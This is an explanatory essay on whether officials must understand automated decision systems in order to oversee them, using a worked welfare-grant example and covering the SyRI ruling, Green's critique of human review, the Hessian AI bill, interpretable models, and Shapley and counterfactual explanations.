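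Officials who don't know the grounds for a result may also be discouraged from overriding it, even when they have the power to. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone who must report each override may let a doubtful result stand if they could not explain why they departed from it. An official who suspects that 32,400 euros is too high, but can't say what is wrong with the figure, might reasonably fear looking careless.

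But epistemic access is not the same as understanding the model. On this account, overseers can be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation as long as they know enough for the task. The paper maps sixteen factors that typically help or hinder oversight, fourteen of which affect what the overseer knows. The understandability of the system is only one of these fourteen. Others include training, exhaustion and time pressure. A caseworker who knows the grant rules well and has twenty minutes for the file may be better placed to help Ms Kramer than a statistician with full access to the model.

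The EDPS builds on these four conditions but words the one about knowledge more strictly, saying that the overseer should have the information needed to "understand and evaluate" the system's decisions. This is partly because the EDPS concentrates on oversight in real time, before a result takes effect, when no applicant has yet complained or sent evidence.

### What each power requires someone to know

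The four powers in the laws on automated decisions require different knowledge, and sometimes different people need to have it. The argument combines these powers into one activity, "correcting a decision".

An official can tell Ms Kramer that a system refused her grant without knowing why, but to explain the refusal, someone in the authority must know which records the system used and how much they mattered. She can then do much of the checking herself, since she knows better than any official which entries in her file really belong to her.

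A review concerns a single case that somebody has already questioned. The official needs to know what the system based its decision on only if other evidence does not settle the facts, as when a self-employed applicant has incomplete accounts.

An official who overrides a result when no one has complained also deals with a single case, but has to find it first. The EDPS recommends that a system for checking welfare eligibility alert a human when income records conflict with the declared income, as they did in Ms Kramer's file. A programmer could build the alert by comparing two numbers, without examining how the model works. The alert would show the official where to look, and a list of the records used would then help explain what had gone wrong.

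Knowing the grounds for one decision does little to help officials decide whether to shut a system off. Suppose an authority has issued 10,000 refusals, and staff check a random 400 of them against proof of income. They find 12 wrong refusals, or 3 per cent, which suggests about 300 in total. They then notice that 10 of the 12 went to people with common surnames, although only 80 people in the sample have such names. The error rate is 12.5 per cent in that group and about 0.6 per cent among everyone else. Staff have found a serious pattern without following any of the model's internal calculations. They could have missed it if they had instead read 400 separate explanations, each mentioning a plausible register entry.

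To decide whether to switch the system off, however, the managers have to know more than the error rate. They also need to know what the system is for, which errors matter most for that purpose, and how well staff would do without it. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 5 per cent of applicants and take until spring to process a winter heating grant, a complete shut-off could leave more people without money. The managers might instead stop the system only for applicants with common surnames. An explanation does become useful here, because managers who learn that the system matches register entries by name alone can have the matching repaired.

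"Opening the black box" therefore covers several demands, and an authority can meet one of them while failing the others.

| What people may demand | Who can use it | Power it mainly serves | What it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records used in one case | The applicant and the reviewing official | Being told, review, override | Faults in the model's weights |
| An explanation of one result | The applicant and the reviewing official | Review and override, where evidence is poor | Whether other people suffer the same error |
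| Error rates for different groups | Managers and supervisory bodies | Shut-off | Whether a particular refusal is wrong |
| The system's purpose and known limits | Managers and officials | Shut-off, and deciding when to be suspicious | Errors that nobody foresaw |
| The code and weights | Auditors and court experts | Checking what the authority says about its system | Much that a caseworker could apply to a file |

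Legislators can regulate one of these demands and overlook another. Sterz and colleagues criticise Article 14 of the AI Act because its list of abilities includes interpreting the system's output but omits the input, which they consider potentially just as important. In Ms Kramer's case, the error is in the input.

### Reasons that a court can check

Public law provides another argument for understanding that does not depend on how well officials spot errors. Authorities normally have to give reasons for their decisions. The person affected uses the reasons to decide whether a challenge is worthwhile, and a court uses them to check whether the authority acted lawfully. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU law, calls this duty a pillar of administrative law designed for both purposes.

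An authority can write a letter giving reasons for ranking one market trader below another even if nobody there knows why the system did so. But somebody will have written those reasons after the ranking, and they may have nothing to do with it. A judge who found them lawful would have approved the letter without learning why the system ranked the traders as it did.

This argument is strongest where the authority has discretion, because the court then has to examine the authority's own considerations. It is weaker for a bound decision, because a German administrative court establishes the facts itself. The court could find that Ms Kramer earns 27,000 euros and order the grant without asking how the model works. The duty also covers only the main grounds of the decision. It has never required an authority to report everything that went through a caseworker's mind, and there is no obvious reason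 why it should require every calculation in a model.

*Between Humans and Machines* (Biber 2024) describes a case in which Italy's education ministry used software to place teachers and assigned thousands of them to the wrong posts. In April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled that the algorithm behind such a decision must be fully "knowable", including its decision-making procedure and the relevant data. The court wanted an explanation of the technical formula that judges and citizens could understand, but did not ask for the complete code. An authority could provide such an explanation for a short set of placement rules, but would struggle to do so for a model with several hundred interacting variables.

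How far the duty to give reasons extends is less clear when a system only informs an official's decision. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* concludes that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear, and that neither the data protection rules for EU institutions nor the AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps. The Court of Justice's Dun & Bradstreet judgment has since filled one of these gaps, but only for the people affected by automated decisions, not for the officials who review those decisions.

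### What the Dutch state kept secret about SyRI

Critics of opaque systems often cite a Dutch case about SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"). The Dutch government used SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It linked files from bodies such as municipalities, the tax administration and the employee insurance agency, and could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, housing and tax. If the linked data produced a potential hit, analysts at an inspectorate checked whether it was a false positive. The minister could then issue a risk report marking the person as worth investigating. Authorities could keep the report for two years, and the law did not require them to tell the person about it.

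Several civil society groups sued the state. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (5 February 2020), the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect for the groups whose claims it admitted or for the people whose interests those groups promote.

The state had withheld the risk model, its indicators and the data used in particular projects, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their conduct to avoid detection. It told the court that the model was a simple decision tree in which each indicator carried points, with more points for less probable ones, and a total above a fixed threshold produced a potential hit. But it gave the judges no way to verify this account and no information about how the inspectorate had validated the model.

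The Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and requires any interference with it to be proportionate to its aim. The court held that the SyRI legislation was too opaque and too hard to verify to meet that test. It saw no obvious way for people to defend themselves against a risk report when they could not find out what had produced it. The judges themselves could not assess whether the model disadvantaged people with low incomes or an immigration background. This was a concern because authorities had applied SyRI only in what they called problem districts.

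The court ruled against the law even though analysts checked for false positives. It considered this check insufficient because the way the analysts made the final selection was secret too. The judges also objected that the law allowed the use of very large amounts of data without a comprehensive independent review beforehand.

The judgment leaves a good deal open. The Hague District Court did not decide:

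- whether a risk report is an automated decision of the kind that the GDPR prohibits
- whether the legislation was clear and accessible enough to serve as a legal basis
- whether it violated the Convention's rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy

The court also did not ban risk profiles as such or order the state to give the claimants the model. It accepted that other legal safeguards might compensate for a lack of insight into the model, but did not say which ones would be enough.

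As far as the court could tell, SyRI was opaque because it was kept secret. If the model was a simple decision tree, the inspectorate's analysts may have understood it well, and the law still failed in court. The case therefore supports the claim that people outside the authority must be able to verify a system, but it doesn't establish that an official needs to understand a system to overrule it.

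A passage quoted in the judgment comes closer to that claim. In it, the advisory division of the Dutch Council of State wrote that the user of a self-learning system does not understand why the system finds a link, and that an authority relying even partly on such a system cannot properly justify its actions. The judges quoted the passage while setting out the material the claimants relied on, and they assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time. Biber, however, treats the passage as something the court recognised.

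### Whether understanding is necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

People who say that officials "need" to understand a system could mean that oversight fails without understanding, that understanding is enough for oversight to work, or just that understanding makes oversight more likely to work.

None of these sources supports the claim that understanding is enough. Sterz and colleagues consider an official who knows everything relevant ineffective if they lack the authority, the concentration or the will to act. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients wrongful debt notices. It says staff had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override the notices, but management put volume ahead of accuracy. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions and suggests that more satisfying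 work could improve overseers' intentions. It concedes, however, that designers may not be able to prevent bad oversight by people with conflicting interests.

Whether understanding is necessary depends on what the official has to understand. Sterz and colleagues make knowledge a necessary condition by definition, not as an experimental finding, and they require only "sufficient" knowledge for the task. An official who corrects Ms Kramer's refusal using her payslips has sufficient knowledge by that standard. Their paper therefore can't show that officials must know how a model reaches its results. The EDPS comes closest to saying so, because it counts information for understanding and evaluating the system's decisions among the necessary conditions. It also states that it offers no legal interpretation, so its report is not an official reading of Article 14. The Italian and Dutch courts required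 transparency mainly for the benefit of citizens and judges.

The sources support only the claim that explanations of individual results can help. Sterz and colleagues write that suitable explanations could "arguably" improve what an overseer knows. The EDPS recommends explainable decisions, but it also lists as a flawed assumption the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight. It is concerned that an explanation may clarify routine cases without revealing that the system is unreliable in an unusual one, and may make a bad result look sound. These positions are compatible, because a reviewer of a credit score may have only the explanation to go on and may still be misled by it.

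The EDPS also quotes a more radical doubt from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about industrial automation in 1983. Bainbridge observed that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than its staff, and then asks the staff to check that it is working. The staff cannot follow the system's calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable". Biber similarly argues that humans cannot examine a whole data-mining process and might detect only obvious failures. If they are right, giving officials access to the grounds for a decision will not be enough for the most complex systems, and anyone who believes that intervention requires understanding should ask authorities to use simpler ones.

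## The views that a fresh decision is enough, or that human review is the wrong safeguard

An official who has Ms Kramer's tax assessment can correct the refusal she received without knowing anything about the model behind it. Some defenders of automation generalise from cases like hers. They accept that nobody in the office may understand the system, but think this does little harm as long as a human will decide the case again on request. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticises human review itself, arguing that people are poor at overseeing algorithms even when they have an explanation, and that a rule that relies on them mainly protects the authority.

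### Automate first, decide again on request

Parycek and Schmidtke make the case for a fresh decision in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Hessischen Gesetzes zur Anwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, an opinion on Hesse's rejected AI bill. Both work at the Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT (ÖFIT), a centre for public-sector IT at the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin. They would let an authority fully automate a decision if it leaves no discretion and rests on fixed legal criteria and structured data. Applicants then get an answer sooner, and staff have more time for difficult cases.

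On this account, humans keep final responsibility without deciding every case, as long as someone can step in and repeat the procedure. The AI objection, which the Hessian bill copied from section 12 of the ITEG, makes this possible. Parycek told the committee hearing of the Hessischer Landtag that people would get a much faster first decision and lose none of their later remedies.

This arrangement doesn't require the official to find the model's mistake, and ordinary appeals work in much the same way. If a caseworker misreads a payslip, the official who handles the objection rereads it and needn't find out whether the caseworker was tired or careless. The applicant doesn't have to find the mistake either. The data protection commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate, in a statement printed in the Hessischer Landtag's *Stellungnahmen von Anzuhörenden* (2025), defended the AI objection partly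 because people don't have to give reasons for it, and they often can't say anything about how the system works.

The same reasoning applies to shutting a system off. Managers who find too many wrong refusals in a sample can stop the system immediately and look for the cause later.

It is less clear how much of public administration the argument covers. A program that applies the one-line income test to a figure from a tax assessment fits the ÖFIT conditions exactly. Ms Kramer's case fits them less well because, although the legal rule is fixed, a model estimates the fact that the rule depends on. A fresh decision helps her only because there is better evidence than the model's estimate.

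Parycek and Schmidtke also welcomed a clause that went beyond bound decisions and would have let authorities automate discretionary acts where their own settled practice already tied them to one outcome. Philipp Richter, speaking for the Rhineland-Palatinate commissioner, was sceptical because an official usually has to examine the individual case to determine whether only one lawful outcome remains, and a rule for a whole group of cases skips that examination.

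The ÖFIT position also has the same gap as the ITEG. The two authors read the Hessian bill as leaving out conventional rule-based programs, which they describe as the normal case in automated administration. If they are right, the remedy their whole argument depends on would have been unavailable for most automated decisions.

### Officials are opaque too

Defenders of automation can also ask why a machine should meet a standard that no official meets. A caseworker who distrusts an applicant's accounts may be reacting to an untidy form or a foreign name, and may sincerely write down a different reason. Experiments that Green cites partly support this. Judges, law students and laypeople put more weight on risk in simulated court decisions after seeing a risk score, and people in such experiments do not realise that the score shifted their attention. If officials don't know what influences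 them, their written reasons are incomplete too. The law has long accepted this and dealt with it by letting a second person decide.

The comparison is fair up to a point. In one respect the model is even easier to examine, since staff can delete a register entry and run the model again, which they can't do with a caseworker. But the difference in scale matters more. A prejudiced caseworker affects only their own files, and a colleague may decide the same kind of case correctly, whereas a model repeats its mistake in every file with the same features.

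The finding about risk scores is also a problem for those who would cite it. If a score can sway a judge without the judge noticing, then seeing 32,400 euros on the screen can sway the official who is supposed to decide Ms Kramer's case afresh.

### What a fresh decision leaves uncorrected

Deciding again from the file works only if the file is correct. The annual income field in Ms Kramer's file might read 32,400 euros, with no sign that a model produced the number. The file might also contain the stranger's register entry, which would look like a second job. If she has sent in payslips from only one employer, a conscientious official deciding without any automated system could add the two incomes together and refuse the grant again.

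The Hessian bill dealt with part of this problem because the Fraktion BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN had adopted the ITEG's duty to check preparatory information that software had processed. But the bill did not require authorities to mark which entries came from a model, so the official might not have known what to check. The Rhineland-Palatinate commissioner asked for a clear statement that people who object may present their view and bring in new facts. Without new facts, the official making a fresh decision can end up rereading the same wrong file.

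A bigger limit is that review happens only if somebody objects. Suppose the system wrongly refuses the grant to 100 households and 10 of them raise an AI objection. Even a reviewer who gets every case right can correct only 10 of the 100 errors. Giving the reviewer better explanations cannot raise that number, so the limit is just as much a problem for critics who want officials to understand the system. Getting more people to object can raise it. If 30 households objected, a reviewer who corrected only half of those cases would still help 15.

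Green expects few people to use such rights. Individuals have to ask for a review themselves, after the decision has already harmed them. Many lack the means or knowledge to do so, and the remedy can be slow. For example, a heating grant needed in January might not arrive until April.

Supporters of the AI objection also expect few people to use it, which they see as an advantage. Alexander Roßnagel, Hesse's data protection commissioner, told the state parliament that his office receives between 4,000 and 5,000 complaints a year. He called this small compared with the enormous amount of personal data that organisations in Hesse process every day, and imagined a similar pattern for AI objections.

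That is reassuring about the workload. But to save time and still protect people, the arrangement needs few objections overall and objections from most people who receive a wrong decision. Both can happen if the system rarely makes mistakes, but a low number of objections does not show that mistakes are rare.

Many people accept wrong refusals from caseworkers too. An authority can also look for errors that nobody has contested, as tax offices do with random samples. The fresh-decision view does not rule this out, but it is an additional safeguard that cannot depend on someone objecting.

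Fresh decisions also do not prevent errors from recurring. Ten successful objections produce ten correct decisions but leave the system unchanged, so somebody still has to find the cause.

Under the Hessian bill, the central office that was to receive reports of such errors was also to document significant problems with systems in areas sensitive for fundamental rights, and report to parliament at least every four years. The reviewing official would only have had to notice that the new result differed from the old one and report this. A technician with access to the system would then have had to work out why. So the fresh-decision view still requires someone to understand the system, but this can be the technician who repairs it rather than the official who reviews Ms Kramer's file.

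### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green, who wrote the article at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. They consist of 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on contested American risk assessments. They ask for different kinds of human involvement:

- 20 restrict decisions that a system makes "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 GDPR does.
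- 14 stress that an official or judge keeps the discretion to depart from the system's result.
- 7 demand that human involvement be "meaningful".

Green finds none of these safeguards convincing. An authority can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves them without real scrutiny. Officials in most high-stakes settings can already depart from the system's result, and Green concludes from the research that people tend to use this discretion badly, accepting wrong advice and overruling good advice.

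The documents that call for meaningful involvement do not define it, but they suggest that the person must be able to disagree with the system, must understand how it reaches its results, and must weigh all the relevant information. Critics of black-box systems demand much the same understanding. Green replies that, in the studies available at the time, explanations had not improved people's use of algorithmic advice and had sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. If that is still true, which is an empirical question, making systems understandable to caseworkers will not make human review an effective safeguard.

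Green also argues that these policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores when sentencing defendants. COMPAS is a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings with each score and otherwise relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

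Green finds this circular. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show a judge a score that is not allowed to change any. A court that doubted the program's accuracy should have kept it away from judges until its accuracy improved.

A ministry introducing the income model could reason as the Wisconsin court did. It might know from tests that the model makes serious errors for people with common names. If the law includes an AI objection, the minister can tell parliament that anyone affected may ask for a human, which reduces the pressure to repair the model before launch.

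This charge also applies to systems that officials can understand. A short, published formula could mark applicants down for living in a poor district. Every official could understand it, and a reviewer who checked the arithmetic would confirm the result. Green argues that even ideal overseers who caught every error could not fix a system with an unjust purpose, and that their success would make it harder to argue for abolishing it.

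### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system instead, because a human with little control over it absorbs the moral and legal responsibility.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought too much water was flowing and turned off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the tank they had to infer it from stayed full. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but had kept the reactor running. Less than two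 weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

The operators in this case lacked a plain reading of the water level, and with one they might well have left the pumps on. This gives some support to the view that overseers need to understand what they oversee. For Ms Kramer's reviewer, though, the equivalent of that reading would be a list of the records behind the estimate, which is much less to ask for than an account of the model.

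Elish opens with a more recent death, that of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. She had been negligent, so there was some basis for blaming her. But *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) reports that she was the only one to carry criminal liability, after pleading guilty, while Uber's self-driving unit faced no charge despite well-documented engineering failures.

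People can be blamed even when they did what they should have done. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) compares a calculated measure of control-room operators' responsibility with the judgement of senior managers. In two scenarios the operators followed every alert, which was the best available strategy, so by that measure they had no responsibility for the outcome. The managers still saw them as much more responsible than the measure implied. A caseworker who sensibly follows a good system might also be blamed for one of its rare mistakes.

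Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a man after a face recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. Representatives of the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because they chose to put such a system into use.

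A rule that requires a human to check every result can make the checker an easy person to blame when the system makes a mistake. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds this happening in current uses of AI, and gives the example of a nurse who takes the blame for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on an older principle from safety engineering, that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs, so anyone who wants fewer errors should change that environment.

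### Pressure to accept the proposal

The regional trade union federation DGB Hessen-Thüringen made a similar complaint about offices in its October 2025 statement to the Hessischer Landtag. It pointed out that checking each of a system's proposals takes time, which reduces the savings that justified the system. Staff then have to choose between checking less and disappointing the people who expected faster work. The federation also objected that nobody had settled who would be liable under employment law for a wrong result.

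Suppose a caseworker decides 20 applications in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. The authority then introduces the income model as decision support and raises the daily target to 60. Checking an estimate properly against an applicant's documents takes 15 minutes, while accepting it takes one. To meet the target, the caseworker can check at most 30 files properly and must accept the other 30 almost unread. No rule requires caseworkers to accept the estimates, but they lack the time to check them all, and reading an on-screen explanation would take more time.

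The DGB noted that a skilled employee may find it harder to decide against an algorithm's advice than to decide without any advice. It added that staff cannot always tell whether a program they use contains AI.

The union federation agrees with Green about the problem but not the solution. It wants humans to keep the final decision, and criticised the bill for allowing any full automation. It asked for training and for a stronger say for staff councils when an authority introduces such systems, including the right to call in outside experts. It was unenthusiastic about the AI objection, which it thought could cancel out the gains in speed.

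### Approval before use

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual case to the decision to adopt a system. The authority would have to show in a written report that the system is suitable and that the planned human oversight works. It would publish the report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before the authority could use the system. Green would assume that human oversight does not work until someone shows otherwise.

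Some uses, such as police face recognition, would be prohibited outright. Whether other uses are allowed would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **System is trustworthy** | The system decides mostly or entirely alone | Humans decide, with the system's help only where research shows a benefit |
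| **System is not trustworthy** | Humans decide, with the system's help only where research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |

The heating grant needs little discretion, so Green would let the income model decide largely on its own if it did well in tests. Green also warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. This is close to the ÖFIT position and differs mostly on timing. Parycek and Schmidtke rely on correcting decisions afterwards, while Green wants evidence that the model works before it makes any.

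If people will work with the system, the authority also has to test how well they do so. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. Ms Kramer's authority could give caseworkers 100 old files for which it knows the true incomes, put a wrong estimate into ten of them and count how many the caseworkers catch. If they catch only three, the authority has little basis for calling their review a safeguard. After the launch, it would keep monitoring how caseworkers use the system, for instance by tracking overrides, because people's use of a system changes over time.

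For the approval stage, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology. Departments must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting.

German and EU rules contain parts of this. Baden-Württemberg requires an evaluation before an automated procedure can become permanent, but by then the trial has already produced binding decisions. Article 27 of the AI Act requires authorities to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, as the Rhineland-Palatinate commissioner reminded the Hessian committee. The assessment has to describe the planned oversight, but it does not have to prove that anyone catches errors, and no elected body has to approve it.

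### What approval cannot replace

Approving a system does nothing for a person who later gets a wrong decision. As Roßnagel pointed out at the Hessian hearing, a system that is right in 99 per cent of 10,000 cases still gets 100 wrong. Automation can make sense for routine mass decisions, but the law needs some way to deal with the exceptions. Green does not really dispute this, and says that simply removing human oversight would be the wrong response. EU law would hardly permit removing it either, if the Court of Justice's reasoning in SCHUFA applies to authorities.

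Green's evidence may also matter less for Ms Kramer than for a defendant in Wisconsin. Green defines human oversight as human judgement when an algorithm delivers its result, as when a judge sees a risk score. Green extends the conclusion to later reviews, arguing that the reviewer is still judging the quality of an algorithm's output. That is true of a prediction about future crimes, because nobody can yet check whether they will happen. But an official who has Ms Kramer's tax assessment can establish her income directly and ignore the estimate. The critique is therefore weakest for bound decisions that rest on facts people can prove, which are also the decisions that best support the fresh-decision view.

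Opaque systems are a problem for institutional approval too. Green counts a system as trustworthy only if outsiders can see its source code, its training data and how its developers built it. A committee deciding on the income model should ask whether the tests included people who share a name, but it will think to ask this only if somebody has told it how the matching works. It is easier to give a committee this understanding than to give it to caseworkers, because a few specialists can examine the system before launch and don't have to explain it to everyone who handles a file.

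Approval could also become a formality. Green concedes that getting robust public participation in such decisions is an unsolved problem. If a council approves a long technical report that none of its members can judge, its approval gives the public the same false sense of security as a caseworker who accepts every estimate.

### Three questions that divide the views

People who demand understanding, people who trust a fresh decision, and Green disagree partly about what the state owes to applicants. Much of the dispute, however, is about facts that someone could find out:

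1. Can anyone explain a system's result well enough for the official who reviews it? If so, authorities have little excuse for reviewing in the dark. If not, those who insist on understanding have to ask for simpler systems, and a fresh decision becomes more attractive wherever documents can settle the facts.
2. Do reviewers catch more errors once they have an explanation? Green's reading of the research is that they do not. If later experiments show that they do, the case for opening the black box to caseworkers becomes much stronger.
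3. Do offices use their powers to overrule a system or stop it? If they rarely do, a clear explanation and a right to a new decision will both achieve little, and Green's demand for proof before launch looks like the better protection.

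## How far a decision can be explained to the official who reviews it

The official reviewing Ms Kramer's case can see that the model estimated her income at 32,400 euros and wants to know why. The authority could have chosen a model simple enough for the official to read. If it chose a complicated one, it can use feature attribution, which divides the estimate among the inputs, or a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the inputs that would have reversed the refusal. It can also give the official records of where the data came from, which version of the model ran and how it performed in tests, though these don't explain the calculation. Only the records can show that the register entry belongs to somebody else.

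### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should try to explain a black box if a model people can understand would do the job. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the authority wouldn't need the original, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases, it misdescribes the other 10 per cent. An official who has only the imitation can't tell whether the case under review is in that 10 per cent.

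To get a readable model, developers penalise complexity during training. The computer searches for the model with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of conditions

If λ is 0.01, the model gains another condition only when that condition cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

One such program produced a three-rule alternative to COMPAS, the American risk score at issue in the Loomis case. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Each extra factor adds another chance of a typing error. If staff get one entry in a hundred wrong, Rudin estimates that more than half of all COMPAS forms contain a mistake (about 73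 per cent, if the mistakes are independent).

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data such as ages, debts and numbers of offences. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on the same dataset. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data. Rudin accepts that deep learning does far better on images.

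The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three rules match a commercial product that experts designed by hand, and a complex learned model might be more accurate. Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning was about as accurate as readable models at predicting reoffending. These studies are more relevant, but reoffending may be hard to predict by any method, which may not be true of income. Still, the income model uses structured data, so a readable version is worth trying.

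Rudin proposes two rules for settling such disputes. The strict one would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would make suppliers report how accurate a readable model would be. If the complex income model were off by 2,100 euros on average and the readable one by 2,300, the authority could at least decide whether 200 euros of accuracy was worth losing the ability to read the model. Building the readable version takes more expert time, and a supplier can't easily charge for a formula short enough for anyone to copy.

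A model can be large and still be readable. It could contain hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, each a short combination of conditions, and the official would need to see only the one that applied.

In Ms Kramer's case, a readable formula might include a line that adds 3,000 euros for a second job listed in the register. The official would see that the entry mattered and might ask her about the job. But the formula would add the same amount even if the job were actually a stranger's.

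### Dividing the estimate between two records

Suppose instead that the model is too complex to read. A technician runs it with and without each of the two records that matter, holding all other inputs fixed. One is Ms Kramer's own earnings record, which is genuine, and the other is the mistaken register match.

| Records the model receives | Estimated income |
|---|---|
| Neither | 24,000 euros |
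| Earnings record only | 29,000 euros |
| Register match only | 26,600 euros |
| Both | 32,400 euros |

Together, the two records raise the estimate by 8,400 euros. The earnings record alone adds 5,000 and the match alone adds 2,600, for a total of 7,600. The model adds the other 800 only when it has both, perhaps because people with a second job alongside a regular one tend to have other income.

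Any attribution method has to decide who gets the 800 euros. The most widely used answer comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in the 1950s how to divide a joint gain fairly among the players of a game. The method adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. With two records there are two orders:

- If the earnings record comes first, it adds 5,000 euros (from 24,000 to 29,000), and the match then adds 3,400 (from 29,000 to 32,400).
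- If the match comes first, it adds 2,600 euros (from 24,000 to 26,600), and the earnings record then adds 5,800 (from 26,600 to 32,400).

The Shapley value of the earnings record is (5,000 + 5,800) / 2 = 5,400 euros, and the match's is (3,400 + 2,600) / 2 = 3,000 euros. They add up to 8,400, as they should, and each record gets half of the 800. Twenty records would require running more than a million combinations, so software such as SHAP, the best-known program of this kind, usually approximates the values.

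The earnings record is the correct one, but an official could easily misread this result and conclude that the record is the problem. Its Shapley value is 5,400 euros, which by coincidence is also the amount by which the estimate exceeds the income Ms Kramer declared.

### Why subtracting an attribution goes wrong

If the technician deletes the false register match and runs the model again, the estimate is 29,000 euros. An official who knows that the match is false would naturally subtract the 3,000 euros attributed to it, which leaves 29,400. The results differ by 400 euros because deleting the match removes the whole 800 euros that the two records produced together, while only half of that amount was attributed to the match.

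Ms Kramer gets her grant on either figure, because both are below 30,000 euros. If the limit were 29,200 euros, subtraction would suggest refusing her, although the model would approve her on corrected data. An attribution divides up the existing estimate, and doesn't show what the model will do once somebody corrects an input.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general version of this. Their proof covers methods, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the difference between the result and a baseline, and in which each share depends only on that input's own effect when inputs act independently of each other. For models as flexible as an ordinary neural network, using such a method to infer how the result responds to a changed input isn't guaranteed to do better than random guessing. A positive share doesn't mean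 that raising the input raises the result, and a share of zero doesn't mean that the input has no effect.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't make every attribution useless. It also concerns inputs that can take many values, while a register match is either present or absent. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding what you want to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which fits Ms Kramer's case well.

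The trouble arises when inputs interact. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a model in which every input receives an equal share of the result, whatever its value. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that some classifiers give a larger share to an irrelevant input than to a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses "irrelevant" for an input that is never needed either to keep the result or to change it. It's unclear how often this happens in models that authorities use. The problem doesn't arise if the inputs simply add up, as in a formula with five fixed weights, and subtracting an input's share then gives the right answer.

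### Asking what would have changed the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else the same. Such a statement does not divide the score among the variables. Ideally, the changed values differ as little as possible from the real ones. For Ms Kramer, it could read: "Without the register match, the model would have estimated your income at 29,000 euros, and you would have received the grant."

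That sentence is true, but it is also true that without the earnings record, the estimate would have been 26,600 euros and she would have received the grant. Nothing in the calculation shows that one of these sentences removes a stranger's data and the other removes her own. A search that could change any input might also report that she would have qualified if she had lived in a smaller flat.

So neither attribution nor a counterfactual reveals that the match is false. Both can draw attention to the match, and the counterfactual does this better because it deals with the decision itself. Wachter and colleagues note that someone trying to correct wrong data may otherwise have to search through tens of thousands of items. If the letter mentions a second job, Ms Kramer can spot the error immediately because she knows she doesn't have one, a fact missing from the explanation.

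For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Rudin objects that the smallest change in the data may not be the easiest one for the person to make, since saving money might be easier or harder than finding a better-paid job. This is a serious problem for advice on how to qualify next time, but it matters much less for someone who wants an error corrected.

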